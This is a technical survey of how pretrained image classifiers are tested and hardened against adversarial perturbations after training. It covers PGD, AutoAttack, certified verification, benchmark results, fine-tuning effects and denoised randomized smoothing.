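# Testing and Hardening Neural Networks After Training

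## What it means to test or harden a network after training

A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives good enough answers on a body of examples. Many users download a network after somebody else has chosen the data and trained it. A pretrained model is a network that has finished training and whose weights are the starting point for further work. Testing it for robustness means finding out how it behaves when somebody tampers with its inputs. Hardening it, or retrofitting, means making it more difficult to fool without training a new network from scratch.

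Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, on 28 February 2026. Few of the popular models were trained to resist tampering. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, describe nearly all the widely used models in public repositories as non-robust. They explain that robust pretraining is expensive and that developers tend to treat robustness as something to acquire later. It is therefore useful to know what can be done after training, whether or not that is the best time to do it.

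### Adversarial examples and the three accuracies

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, within a stated limit, to make the model get it wrong. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, shows a photograph of a pig that a classifier labels an airliner after the addition of noise too faint to see. Random noise seldom has this effect, so the attacker has to work out which way to change each pixel.

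Whether an input has changed only "slightly" depends on how the change, written δ, is measured. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length. The perturbation size ε caps whichever norm the tester has chosen. With pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel value at once, each by at most eight steps. A value of ε means little without its norm. In CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour pictures in ten classes, each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing all of them by 8/255 produces a δ with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than fifty times its ℓ∞ norm. Neither norm covers every change a person would call small. For example, tilting a picture by a few degrees changes many pixel values a great deal.

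Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given set of attacks. It is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where these failed. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a guarantee that no perturbation up to ε changes the answer. The guarantee usually comes from a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property for every input in a region. Complete verifiers mostly work by branch and bound, splitting the problem wherever their estimates are too loose. A verifier can run out of time on an input that is safe, so certified accuracy is a lower bound, and the true value lies between it and the robust accuracy measured with attacks.

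### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on average, the loss L being a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. No adversary appears in that goal, and there is little reason to expect protection from one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the adversary into the objective:

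$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In adversarial training, the attacker picks, for each example x with correct label y, the permitted perturbation δ that maximizes the loss. The trainer then picks the weights that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data distribution D.

If the trainer could solve the inner problem exactly, a small enough loss would amount to a guarantee. For a deep network the inner problem has a great many local peaks, and Mądry and colleagues settle for an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD). Against an ℓ∞ limit it goes like this:

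1. Start from a random point in the box of inputs within ε of x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each pixel, the direction that makes the model's answer worse.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in that direction, using only the sign of the gradient and ignoring its size.
4. Clip: if a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, set it back to the edge of the box.
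5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

One round is therefore

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)),\; x-\varepsilon,\; x+\varepsilon\big).$$

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used an attack with seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8, measured in brightness levels. The steps total 14, which is more than enough to reach the edge of the allowed box from its centre, so clipping is needed to keep the attack inside. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

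The trainer attacks a batch of examples using the current weights, updates the weights on the altered batch, and repeats with the next batch. With a seven-step attack, every update needs seven extra gradient computations, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation. The theoretical justification for this update is Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the maximising point. The theorem's assumptions do not strictly hold for these networks, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

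After ordinary training, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of clean test pictures correctly. After adversarial training, it scored 87.3% on clean pictures, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. The last three figures come from the same weights and differ only in the attacker's effort, so a tester who stopped at FGSM would have overstated the model's robustness by about ten points. To look for stronger attacks, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and found the final losses tightly bunched, with no outliers. This is decent evidence, though not proof, against a much stronger attack of the same gradient-following kind, and they concede that isolated worse points may exist.

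Because PGD can miss the worst input, adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training minimises an upper bound. It computes this bound with the same kind of method a verifier uses, so that the network is easier to prove robust as well as harder to fool.

### Measuring, wrapping and changing

Testing a finished model requires no training and doesn't change it, so every earlier test result remains valid. Testing also doesn't improve the model, and it may reveal weaknesses. Mądry and colleagues trained an ordinary network to read handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy on clean images, but its accuracy fell to 6.4% under the FGSM attack at ε = 0.3.

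Someone who measures a network's robustness mainly gives up proof of it. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compares adversarial and certified training on CIFAR-10, using the same architecture for both and a standard suite of attacks to measure robustness.

| ε (ℓ∞) | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
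| 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | Certified | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | Certified | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

The certified figure is only 1.2% because the verifier, with up to 600 seconds per picture, could almost never finish a proof, not because attacks succeed on all the other pictures. For the adversarially trained network at 2/255, true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 1.2% and 73.3%, though this range is approximate because the certified column covers only the first 500 test pictures. Certified training narrows that gap to about six points but lowers clean accuracy by nearly seven. At 8/255, it narrows the gap to one point but lowers clean accuracy by 23. The comparison slightly favors certified training because De Palma's certified networks also used the adversarially trained ones as teachers. Without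 a teacher, certified training at 2/255 averaged 79.8% clean and 63.5% certified accuracy.

Designing a network for proof makes it easier to verify. In a drone-control task in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a leading verifier, a model from certified training took one-fifth as long to verify as a model trained on counterexamples. Verifying such networks can still be hard. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University contributed six networks from certified training to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) because their complete verification had become a bottleneck. Someone testing an ordinary pretrained model can expect an attack result but, at any useful ε, probably no certificate.

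Wrapping means adding a component around the model without changing its weights. The component might clean up the input before it reaches the model, or reject inputs that look suspicious. Randomized smoothing is a wrapper that takes the majority answer over many noisy copies of an input, and it yields a certificate that holds only with a stated probability. Wrapping saves a lot of computation because the big network isn't retrained, and an operator can remove the wrapper if it works poorly. However, each query takes more computation, and the network inside is as easy to fool as before. Any robustness belongs to the wrapper and network combined, so a tester has to attack them together. Wrappers have a poor record. In their lecture notes, Mądry and colleagues warn that researchers have repeatedly broken ad-hoc defences, often very quickly, and they ask for evaluation against adaptive adversaries,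 which are attackers who know about the defence and target it.

Adversarial fine-tuning, which is adversarial training that starts from a pretrained model, changes the weights and can move the decision boundary itself. It also keeps much of the benefit of starting from pretrained weights, which Ngnawé and colleagues describe as faster convergence, better generalisation than training from scratch, and less computation, especially where labelled data is scarce. But the features in those weights were learned without regard to attacks. When the researchers adversarially fine-tuned two ordinary image models on five datasets at ε = 4/255, clean accuracy was at least 10% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning in every case. In extreme cases, over the range of ε they tried, it fell below 5%, too low for the model to be useful. Training for robustness from the beginning also lowers clean accuracy, as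 the table above shows, so the 10% loss is not due entirely to adding robustness after pretraining.

Most changes to deployed models have nothing to do with robustness. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, name the common ones:

- Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on new data, usually to fit it to a particular task.
- Pruning removes weights that contribute little, to make the network smaller and faster.
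- Quantisation stores the weights as coarser numbers, with fewer bits each, to save memory and time.
- Repair adjusts the weights to correct particular wrong answers while keeping the right ones.

These operations are common. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced how 1.86 million models on Hugging Face were derived from one another. One language model from IBM had 146 descendants over five generations, and of the eighteen derived directly from it, five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantised copies. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found a layer of intermediaries who quantise and adapt other people's models, and a fivefold rise in quantisation among the models people download. A user may well be running a copy that is several edits removed from the version that was tested.

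### What an update does to a certificate

A classifier with two inputs is enough to show the problem, and one can check all of it by hand. Let the model compute the score w·x and answer "yes" when the score is positive and "no" when it is negative. A change δ to the input changes the score by w·δ. An attacker who may move each coordinate by at most ε does the most damage to a "yes" by moving every coordinate against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε(|w₁| + |w₂|), or ε‖w‖₁. The answer can flip once that equals the score, so the exact ℓ∞ radius, the distance within which no perturbation changes the answer, is

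$$r_\infty(x) = \frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|_1}.$$

In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) prove this for any number of inputs, along with the versions for other norms. For ℓ2, the divisor is the Euclidean length of w.

For the input x = (0.6, 0.3) and weights w = (2, −1), the score is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9 and ‖w‖₁ is 3, so the radius is 0.9/3 = 0.3. An attacker who changes each coordinate by 0.3 in the worst direction reaches (0.3, 0.6), where the score is zero. If every coordinate changes by less than 0.3, the answer stays "yes". This calculation fully certifies the answer for this input, but it would have to be redone if the weights changed.

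| Weights | Score at x | ‖w‖₁ | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1), original | 0.9 | 3 | 0.30 |
| (4, −3), updated | 1.5 | 7 | 0.21 |
| (4, −2), doubled | 1.8 | 6 | 0.30 |
| (2, 0), pruned | 1.2 | 2 | 0.60 |

With w = (4, −3), the model still answers "yes" at x and its score there rises by two thirds, but the radius falls to 1.5/7, or about 0.21. The input (0.35, 0.55) is 0.25 away from x, inside the region that the old certificate covered. Its score is 0.15 with the old weights and −0.25 with the new ones. The certificate was correct for the old weights but is false for the new ones, and checking the answer and score at x would not reveal this.

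The other rows show that an update does not always shrink the certified radius. Doubling both weights doubles the score but leaves the radius unchanged, so a larger score does not indicate more or less robustness. Pruning the second weight to zero doubles the radius at x, but it also changes the answer at another point, (0.2, 0.5), from "no" (score −0.1) to "yes" (score 0.4). The only way to know whether an update shrinks, preserves or enlarges a certificate is to recompute the radius for the new weights.

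For a linear model, that takes one division. For a deep network, the time needed for complete verification can grow exponentially with the network's size in the worst case. Ugare and colleagues point out that the verifiers of the time also had to start over after even a slight change to the network. They add that developers therefore kept judging their networks mainly by accuracy on a test set. In the example above, the update to (4, −3) would have counted as a success on a test set containing x.

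## Measuring finished image models under attack

Pretrained models seldom come with a certificate, so testers usually measure the robustness of a finished checkpoint (a saved set of weights) by attacking it. If an attack fails on an image, either no harmful perturbation exists within ε or the attack missed it, and the test result is the same either way. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that such misses are common. They retested 49 published robust models and, for all but one, found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of the models and 30 points for eight.

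### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein traced much of the overestimation to the way people ran PGD, the step-by-step gradient attack described above. The tester has to choose a step size, and a bad choice weakens the attack. Most papers also relied on PGD or a weaker relative of it, so anything that happened to stop that one kind of attack counted as robustness. Their replacement, AutoAttack, has no settings to tune and combines four attacks:

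- APGD-CE is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε. At set intervals it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stalled, and then resumes from the best point it has found.
- APGD-T uses the same search with a different loss and aims in turn at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- FAB-T looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and succeeds if that perturbation is within ε.
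- Square Attack makes random changes to the picture and keeps those that help. It uses the model's output scores but no gradients, and makes up to 5,000 queries per picture.

Each attack after the first runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones, and an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

### Gradient masking

APGD-T needs a different loss because the usual one, cross-entropy, can leave an attacker with no gradient to follow. A classifier computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities $p_i$. For an input whose correct class is y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

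$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

Multiplying every logit by 1,000 doesn't change which one is largest, so the model gives the same answers and is exactly as easy to fool as before. But if the model had the right answer, $p_y$ is now almost exactly 1 and the other probabilities are almost 0, so every term above nearly vanishes and the computer rounds the gradient to zero. This is an example of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but following the gradient no longer finds them.

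Croce and Hein therefore designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{m - z_y}{a - c},$$

where m is the largest logit of any wrong class, and a and c are the largest and third-largest logits overall. Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same. APGD-T uses a version of this loss aimed at one chosen wrong class.

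The table shows Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 networks, with ε at or very near 8/255. One is the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues, and the other three use defences by Atzmon, Pang, Xiao and their respective colleagues. Each attack column gives the accuracy under that attack alone.

| Network | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | All four | Originally reported |
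|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Atzmon | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

For the Mądry network, the three gradient-based attacks give accuracies within half a percentage point of each other, which is reassuring. The Pang network keeps 89.5% accuracy under APGD-CE but 0% under APGD-T, so a tester who ran only APGD-CE would have greatly overestimated its robustness. On the Xiao network, FAB-T fails on every image, and Square Attack is the most effective. Square Attack has less information than the other attacks because it does not use gradients, so its better result suggests that the gradients are misleading.

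AutoAttack's upper bound on robust accuracy can be very tight. One network for classifying handwritten digits kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack and had a proven lower bound of 93.32%, but it had been trained to make its robustness easier to prove.

### RobustBench and its current standing

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. They assume the attacker knows the model fully, and they fix the maximum perturbation size, ε, in advance. For CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100, ε is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm or 0.5 in ℓ2. For ImageNet, a much larger photograph dataset, it is 4/255 in ℓ∞.

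Croce and colleagues also restrict which models people may submit. A model must have gradients that are generally non-zero, always give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. They argue that defences which break these rules usually make standard attacks fail without making the model much harder to fool. They acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard, since randomness, for example, can provide real and even certified robustness.

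AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for models that satisfy the rules. Because Square Attack had done so well on the Xiao network, Croce and colleagues ran it with 30 random restarts instead of one, which cut robust accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved. The leaderboard also has a column for the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has obtained with any attack.

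By that column, the leader on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list is a very wide network from 2024, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. An ordinarily trained network on the same list has 94.78% clean accuracy but 0.0% robust accuracy. The newest entries date from 2024, so the list is a poor guide to later defences. AutoAttack was still in use in 2026, when *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* applied it to 1,024 images per model, citing its fixed settings, convergence checks and variety of attacks.

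The leaderboard does not show how much lower each robust model's clean accuracy is than an ordinary model's. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models' clean accuracy was on average 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 (ℓ∞) and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. Many of the CIFAR-10 comparisons used a similar architecture because an exact match was not available, but the 41 exact matches give a similar gap of 7.9 points.

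### Attacking an added defence together with the model

Some leaderboard entries add a new component to a finished robust network, and they show why a tester needs attacks designed against the whole system. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes an operator that a developer inserts before every activation function of an adversarially trained network. For each channel of internal features, the operator blocks variation close to the channel's average value. Small changes to the input may then have no effect at that point in the network, which could stop an attacker. But because the operator's output is constant near the average, its gradient there is zero.

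A standard remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The tester runs the real component when computing the model's answer but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing gradients. The attack can then follow these gradients, and the tester still checks every adversarial example against the real system.

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 lists let readers compare three networks with and without the MeanSparse add-on, and one with and without a neural ODE block.

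| Component and network | AutoAttack, with component | Lowest known, with component | Lowest known, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| Neural ODE block, WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

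Judged by AutoAttack alone, the component appears to have helped in all four cases, yet the lowest known figure is below that of the network without it. Two of the differences are well under a point, which is too small to show that MeanSparse does harm, but its apparent gain disappears. For the neural ODE block, the tester ran APGD on the base network without the block, then tried the resulting images on the full system. Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack alone, so it still lists the MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10.

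Attacks on randomised defences need a different adaptation because the gradient changes from one run to the next. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradient computations before each step, which lowered one such defence's accuracy under attack from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does to robustness

Most people who fine-tune a downloaded model want accuracy on their own task and do nothing about attacks. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues measured how robustness changes during fine-tuning. They started from ViT-Base, an image model pretrained on 14 million pictures, and produced 231 fine-tuned models using seven methods and six datasets. They attacked each model every 50 updates up to update 700, every 1,000 up to 3,000, and every 6,000 after that. In total, they ran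 about 2,100 adversarial tests and about 2,000 tests on pictures in unfamiliar styles.

The attack was PGD with 15 steps of 0.25/255 and ε = 1/255, so it could change each pixel value by at most one brightness level. That is an eighth of RobustBench's ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10, so the results are not comparable with the leaderboard. The models had no defence, and their accuracy would probably have fallen to about zero at 8/255.

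On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, robust accuracy and clean accuracy rose together at first. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% around update 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of fine-tuning. Clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 updates. Li and colleagues saw robustness rise and then fall with all seven methods, but the fall depended on the task. Robustness stayed fairly stable on CIFAR-10 while clean accuracy gained its last two points, whereas it dropped sharply on Caltech256 and on sets of bird species and dog breeds as clean accuracy gained its last ten. Li and colleagues suggest that telling similar birds apart forces a model to rely on fine details that an attacker can easily alter.

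To compare methods, the researchers plotted clean accuracy against robust accuracy for every checkpoint and kept those that no other checkpoint beat on both. They then measured the area under the resulting curve, where a larger area means a better trade-off between the two accuracies.

| Method | What it trains | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | Bias terms only | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
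| Compacter | Small inserted layers, compressed | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| LoRA | Low-rank changes to attention weights | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| (IA)³ | Multipliers on internal features | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Adapter | Small inserted layers | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | Final layer only | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

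Li and colleagues recommend BitFit for simple tasks and Compacter for complex ones. The table supports a simpler reading, since BitFit comes first on two datasets and within 0.01 of first on the other three. Their broader claim, that methods working around the attention layers strike a better balance, fits less well: LoRA and Adapter have the two lowest areas on Caltech256. (The abstract also puts Compacter 57.5% above average on Caltech256. The areas give 24% there and 57.5% on the dogs, so the two figures seem to have changed places.)

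The area reflects the best checkpoints from any stage of fine-tuning, but most people keep the last one. BitFit's robustness peaks higher than that of LoRA and Adapter, then falls somewhat faster. Anyone who wants BitFit's advantage would have to test for robustness during fine-tuning and stop early, giving up some clean accuracy.

Li and colleagues also offer a small mathematical model to explain why full fine-tuning does poorly. A classifier relies on d weak features, each shifted by η towards the correct class with added noise, and fine-tuning changes k of its d weights. They calculate that 99% accuracy requires η ≥ 2.33/√(k + d), so changing more weights lets the classifier rely on weaker, more fragile features. But they treat the noise reaching the old weights and the noise reaching the update as independent, although both act on the same features. When k = d, the update doubles every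 weight, which changes no answers, so the requirement stays at 2.33/√d instead of falling to 2.33/√(2d) as the formula predicts, and the case against full fine-tuning therefore rests on the measurements.

The evaluation used only PGD, because attacking so many checkpoints took a lot of compute. Stronger attacks would probably lower the measured robustness, but they are less likely to remove the decline. Models usually grow more confident as fine-tuning proceeds, and high confidence weakens an attack based on cross-entropy, which would make the later checkpoints look more robust than they are.

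A method that does well on unfamiliar image styles can still do poorly under attack. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on one kind of image, such as clip art, and tested them on others, such as sketches. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles rose and then levelled off, with only a slight decline late in fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning did best, averaging 73%, and linear probing did worst, at 61%.

### Weaknesses inherited from pretraining

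Fine-tuned models may also inherit weaknesses from the pretrained weights. In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) compared networks fine-tuned from ImageNet weights with networks of the same architecture trained from scratch on the target data. They attacked the networks with ten-step PGD and, as a check, AutoAttack, both at ε = 0.5 (apparently half a brightness level). They also made a simple dataset of letter images, called Alphabet.

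| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | From scratch | 60.6% | 40.2% | 5.6% |
| Pets | Fine-tuned | 89.8% | 15.7% | 1.0% |
| Flowers | From scratch | 61.3% | 56.0% | 3.5% |
| Flowers | Fine-tuned | 92.0% | 27.9% | 11.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | From scratch | 95.4% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuned | 95.5% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Alphabet | From scratch | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
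| Alphabet | Fine-tuned | 99.9% | 2.9% | 0.0% |

Under PGD, the fine-tuned network is far less robust on every dataset. Under AutoAttack, the gap shrinks to a few points on Pets, and the fine-tuned network is the more robust one on Flowers. The CIFAR-10 and Alphabet results are the most convincing, because clean accuracy is almost equal and the gap appears under both attacks.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the source of the weakness using universal perturbations, single noise patterns that mislead a model on most pictures. Perturbations computed on the pretrained ImageNet model greatly reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks but barely affected those trained from scratch. This is good evidence that fine-tuned networks keep some of the pretrained model's non-robust features, which help with classification but which a tiny perturbation can overturn.

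Li and colleagues lean towards a different explanation: the pretrained features are relatively robust, and the model picks up fragile ones from the new data. Both explanations could be true, because inherited features could leave a network weak from the start and further training could make it weaker. Li and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell when a model learns which features, and propose tracking attacks built from both the old and the new data.

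### Resistance to natural corruptions

Noise, blur, fog and poor contrast also degrade images, but they aren't chosen to defeat a particular model. Corruption robustness is a model's average accuracy over many such changes, while adversarial robustness is its accuracy under the worst change allowed within a limit. Croce and colleagues keep separate leaderboards for the two. They found that networks trained against attacks, particularly ℓ2 attacks, also tend to classify corrupted CIFAR-10 images more accurately, but the two kinds of robustness still need to be measured separately.

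Yang, Shi and colleagues reported in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (August 2026) that some corruption robustness appears early in ordinary training and then fades. They compared a network's internal features for clean and corrupted versions of the same picture. In the shallow layers, which process the picture first, the two sets of features were most alike early in training and became less alike later. The deeper layers showed no such trend. When the researchers froze shallow layers from different stages of training and retrained the rest of the network, using layers from the early stages produced a network whose loss changed less under perturbation.

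Their remedy, asymmetric weight reversion, works as follows:

1. Save a copy of the shallow layers early in training.
2. Continue training the whole network normally.
3. At a chosen later epoch, put the saved shallow layers back.
4. Finish training with a much lower learning rate for those layers, so that the deeper layers adapt to them.

A simpler variant freezes the shallow layers early and never restores anything. On ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 network scored 39.2%. Freezing raised this to 42.5% and reversion to 43.1%. Reversion combined with a stronger training recipe reached 46.5%, but some of that gain may come from the recipe.

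The benefit of reversion varies widely. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it lowered the average corruption error, which is measured relative to a reference model, from 88.0 to 76.5 for one wide network, but only from 89.8 to 88.5 for a small mobile one. When Yang and colleagues added reversion to common data-augmentation methods on the full ImageNet, accuracy on clean images fell by about two points. On real driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, their approach improved the average segmentation score by only 0.1 points for one model they tried and 0.7 for the other.

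Reversion changes the course of training, so it is of limited use for a finished model. In tests with a smaller network, accuracy on corrupted pictures was highest when the researchers restored the layers at epoch 20, and it dropped when they waited beyond epoch 35. The method also needs the saved early layers, which someone who downloads only the final weights does not have.

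## Adding a denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier

Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an input and, unlike most wrappers, comes with a proof of robustness. The proof covers the whole system and works for any classifier, but the guarantee is useful only if the classifier handles noise well. A denoiser that first cleans up each noisy copy lets a classifier trained only on clean pictures do this.

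### The smoothing guarantee

Let f be the original classifier. The smoothed classifier g gives whichever answer f gives most often when Gaussian noise η, with standard deviation σ, changes every coordinate of the input independently:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \Pr\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose f answers "cat" on a share p of all noisy copies of x, with p above one half. The proof works out how far an attacker must move x before "cat" can lose its majority:

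1. The noisy copies form a round cloud centred on x. A share p of the cloud lies in the region of inputs that f labels "cat".
2. An attacker who adds a change of ℓ2 length r moves the whole cloud by r. The region stays where it is, so part of the cloud may leave it.
3. The proof assumes nothing about the region's shape, so it has to allow for the worst one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the worst shape is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat wall. The wall is at right angles to the attacker's change, and the attacker pushes the cloud towards it.
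4. Only the distance to the wall now matters. It equals σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. After the attack the wall is r closer, and the share of the cloud still on the "cat" side is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).
5. That share stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

The certified radius is therefore

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. At worst, an attacker can cut the share of "cat" answers from 90% to 61% by moving the input by 0.5, and to 50% by moving it by 0.64.

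Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this bound in 2019 and showed that it is tight, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) gives a version that also uses the runner-up's probability, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). It reduces to the formula above when the runner-up has all the remaining probability.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so testers estimate it by sampling. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The tester classifies 100 noisy copies of the input to pick a candidate answer, then classifies 10,000 or 100,000 fresh copies to compute a lower confidence bound on that answer's probability. The tester uses this bound as p. If the bound is not above one half, the system abstains. The usual confidence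 setting allows at most a 0.1% chance that the radius for a given input is too large.

The number of copies sampled also limits the radius. If all 10,000 copies get the same answer, the lower bound on p is only 0.9993, so R cannot exceed 3.2σ. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises by only 19%, to 3.8σ.

### Denoised smoothing

At σ = 0.25, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the noise typically changes each pixel value by tens of brightness levels out of 255. In a CIFAR-10 picture, the noise has an ℓ2 length of about 14, while the certified radius it supports is less than 1. A classifier trained on clean pictures has had no training on noise like this. Salman and colleagues smoothed an ordinary CIFAR-10 network without a denoiser, and it classified about 10% of pictures correctly, no better than guessing among ten classes.

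The usual remedy was to train the classifier on noisy pictures. Salman and colleagues left the classifier as it was and trained a denoiser to go in front of it. They smoothed the denoiser and classifier as a single function, so the proof applies unchanged, even to attacks that target the denoiser. The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added, and doesn't need to recognise the attacker's perturbation.

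The simplest way to train a denoiser is to make its output match the original picture, pixel by pixel. Salman and colleagues got better certificates from a "stability" objective, which trains the denoiser so that the classifier gives the denoised picture the same label as the clean one. The resulting pictures contain strange artefacts. This objective needs gradients from the classifier (white-box access) but leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. When they could only query the classifier (black-box access), they trained the denoiser using substitute classifiers instead.

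The table gives certified accuracy, in per cent, at four ℓ2 radii. At each radius it shows the best result over several noise levels.

| Network | Set-up | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | No denoiser | 32 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| | Denoiser, black-box | 48 | 31 | 12 | 4 |
| | Denoiser, white-box | 50 | 33 | 14 | 6 |
| | Classifier trained on noise | 62 | 52 | 39 | 29 |
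| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | No denoiser | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| | Denoiser, black-box | 45 | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| | Denoiser, white-box | 56 | 41 | 19 | 13 |
| | Classifier trained on noise | 59 | 45 | 21 | 13 |

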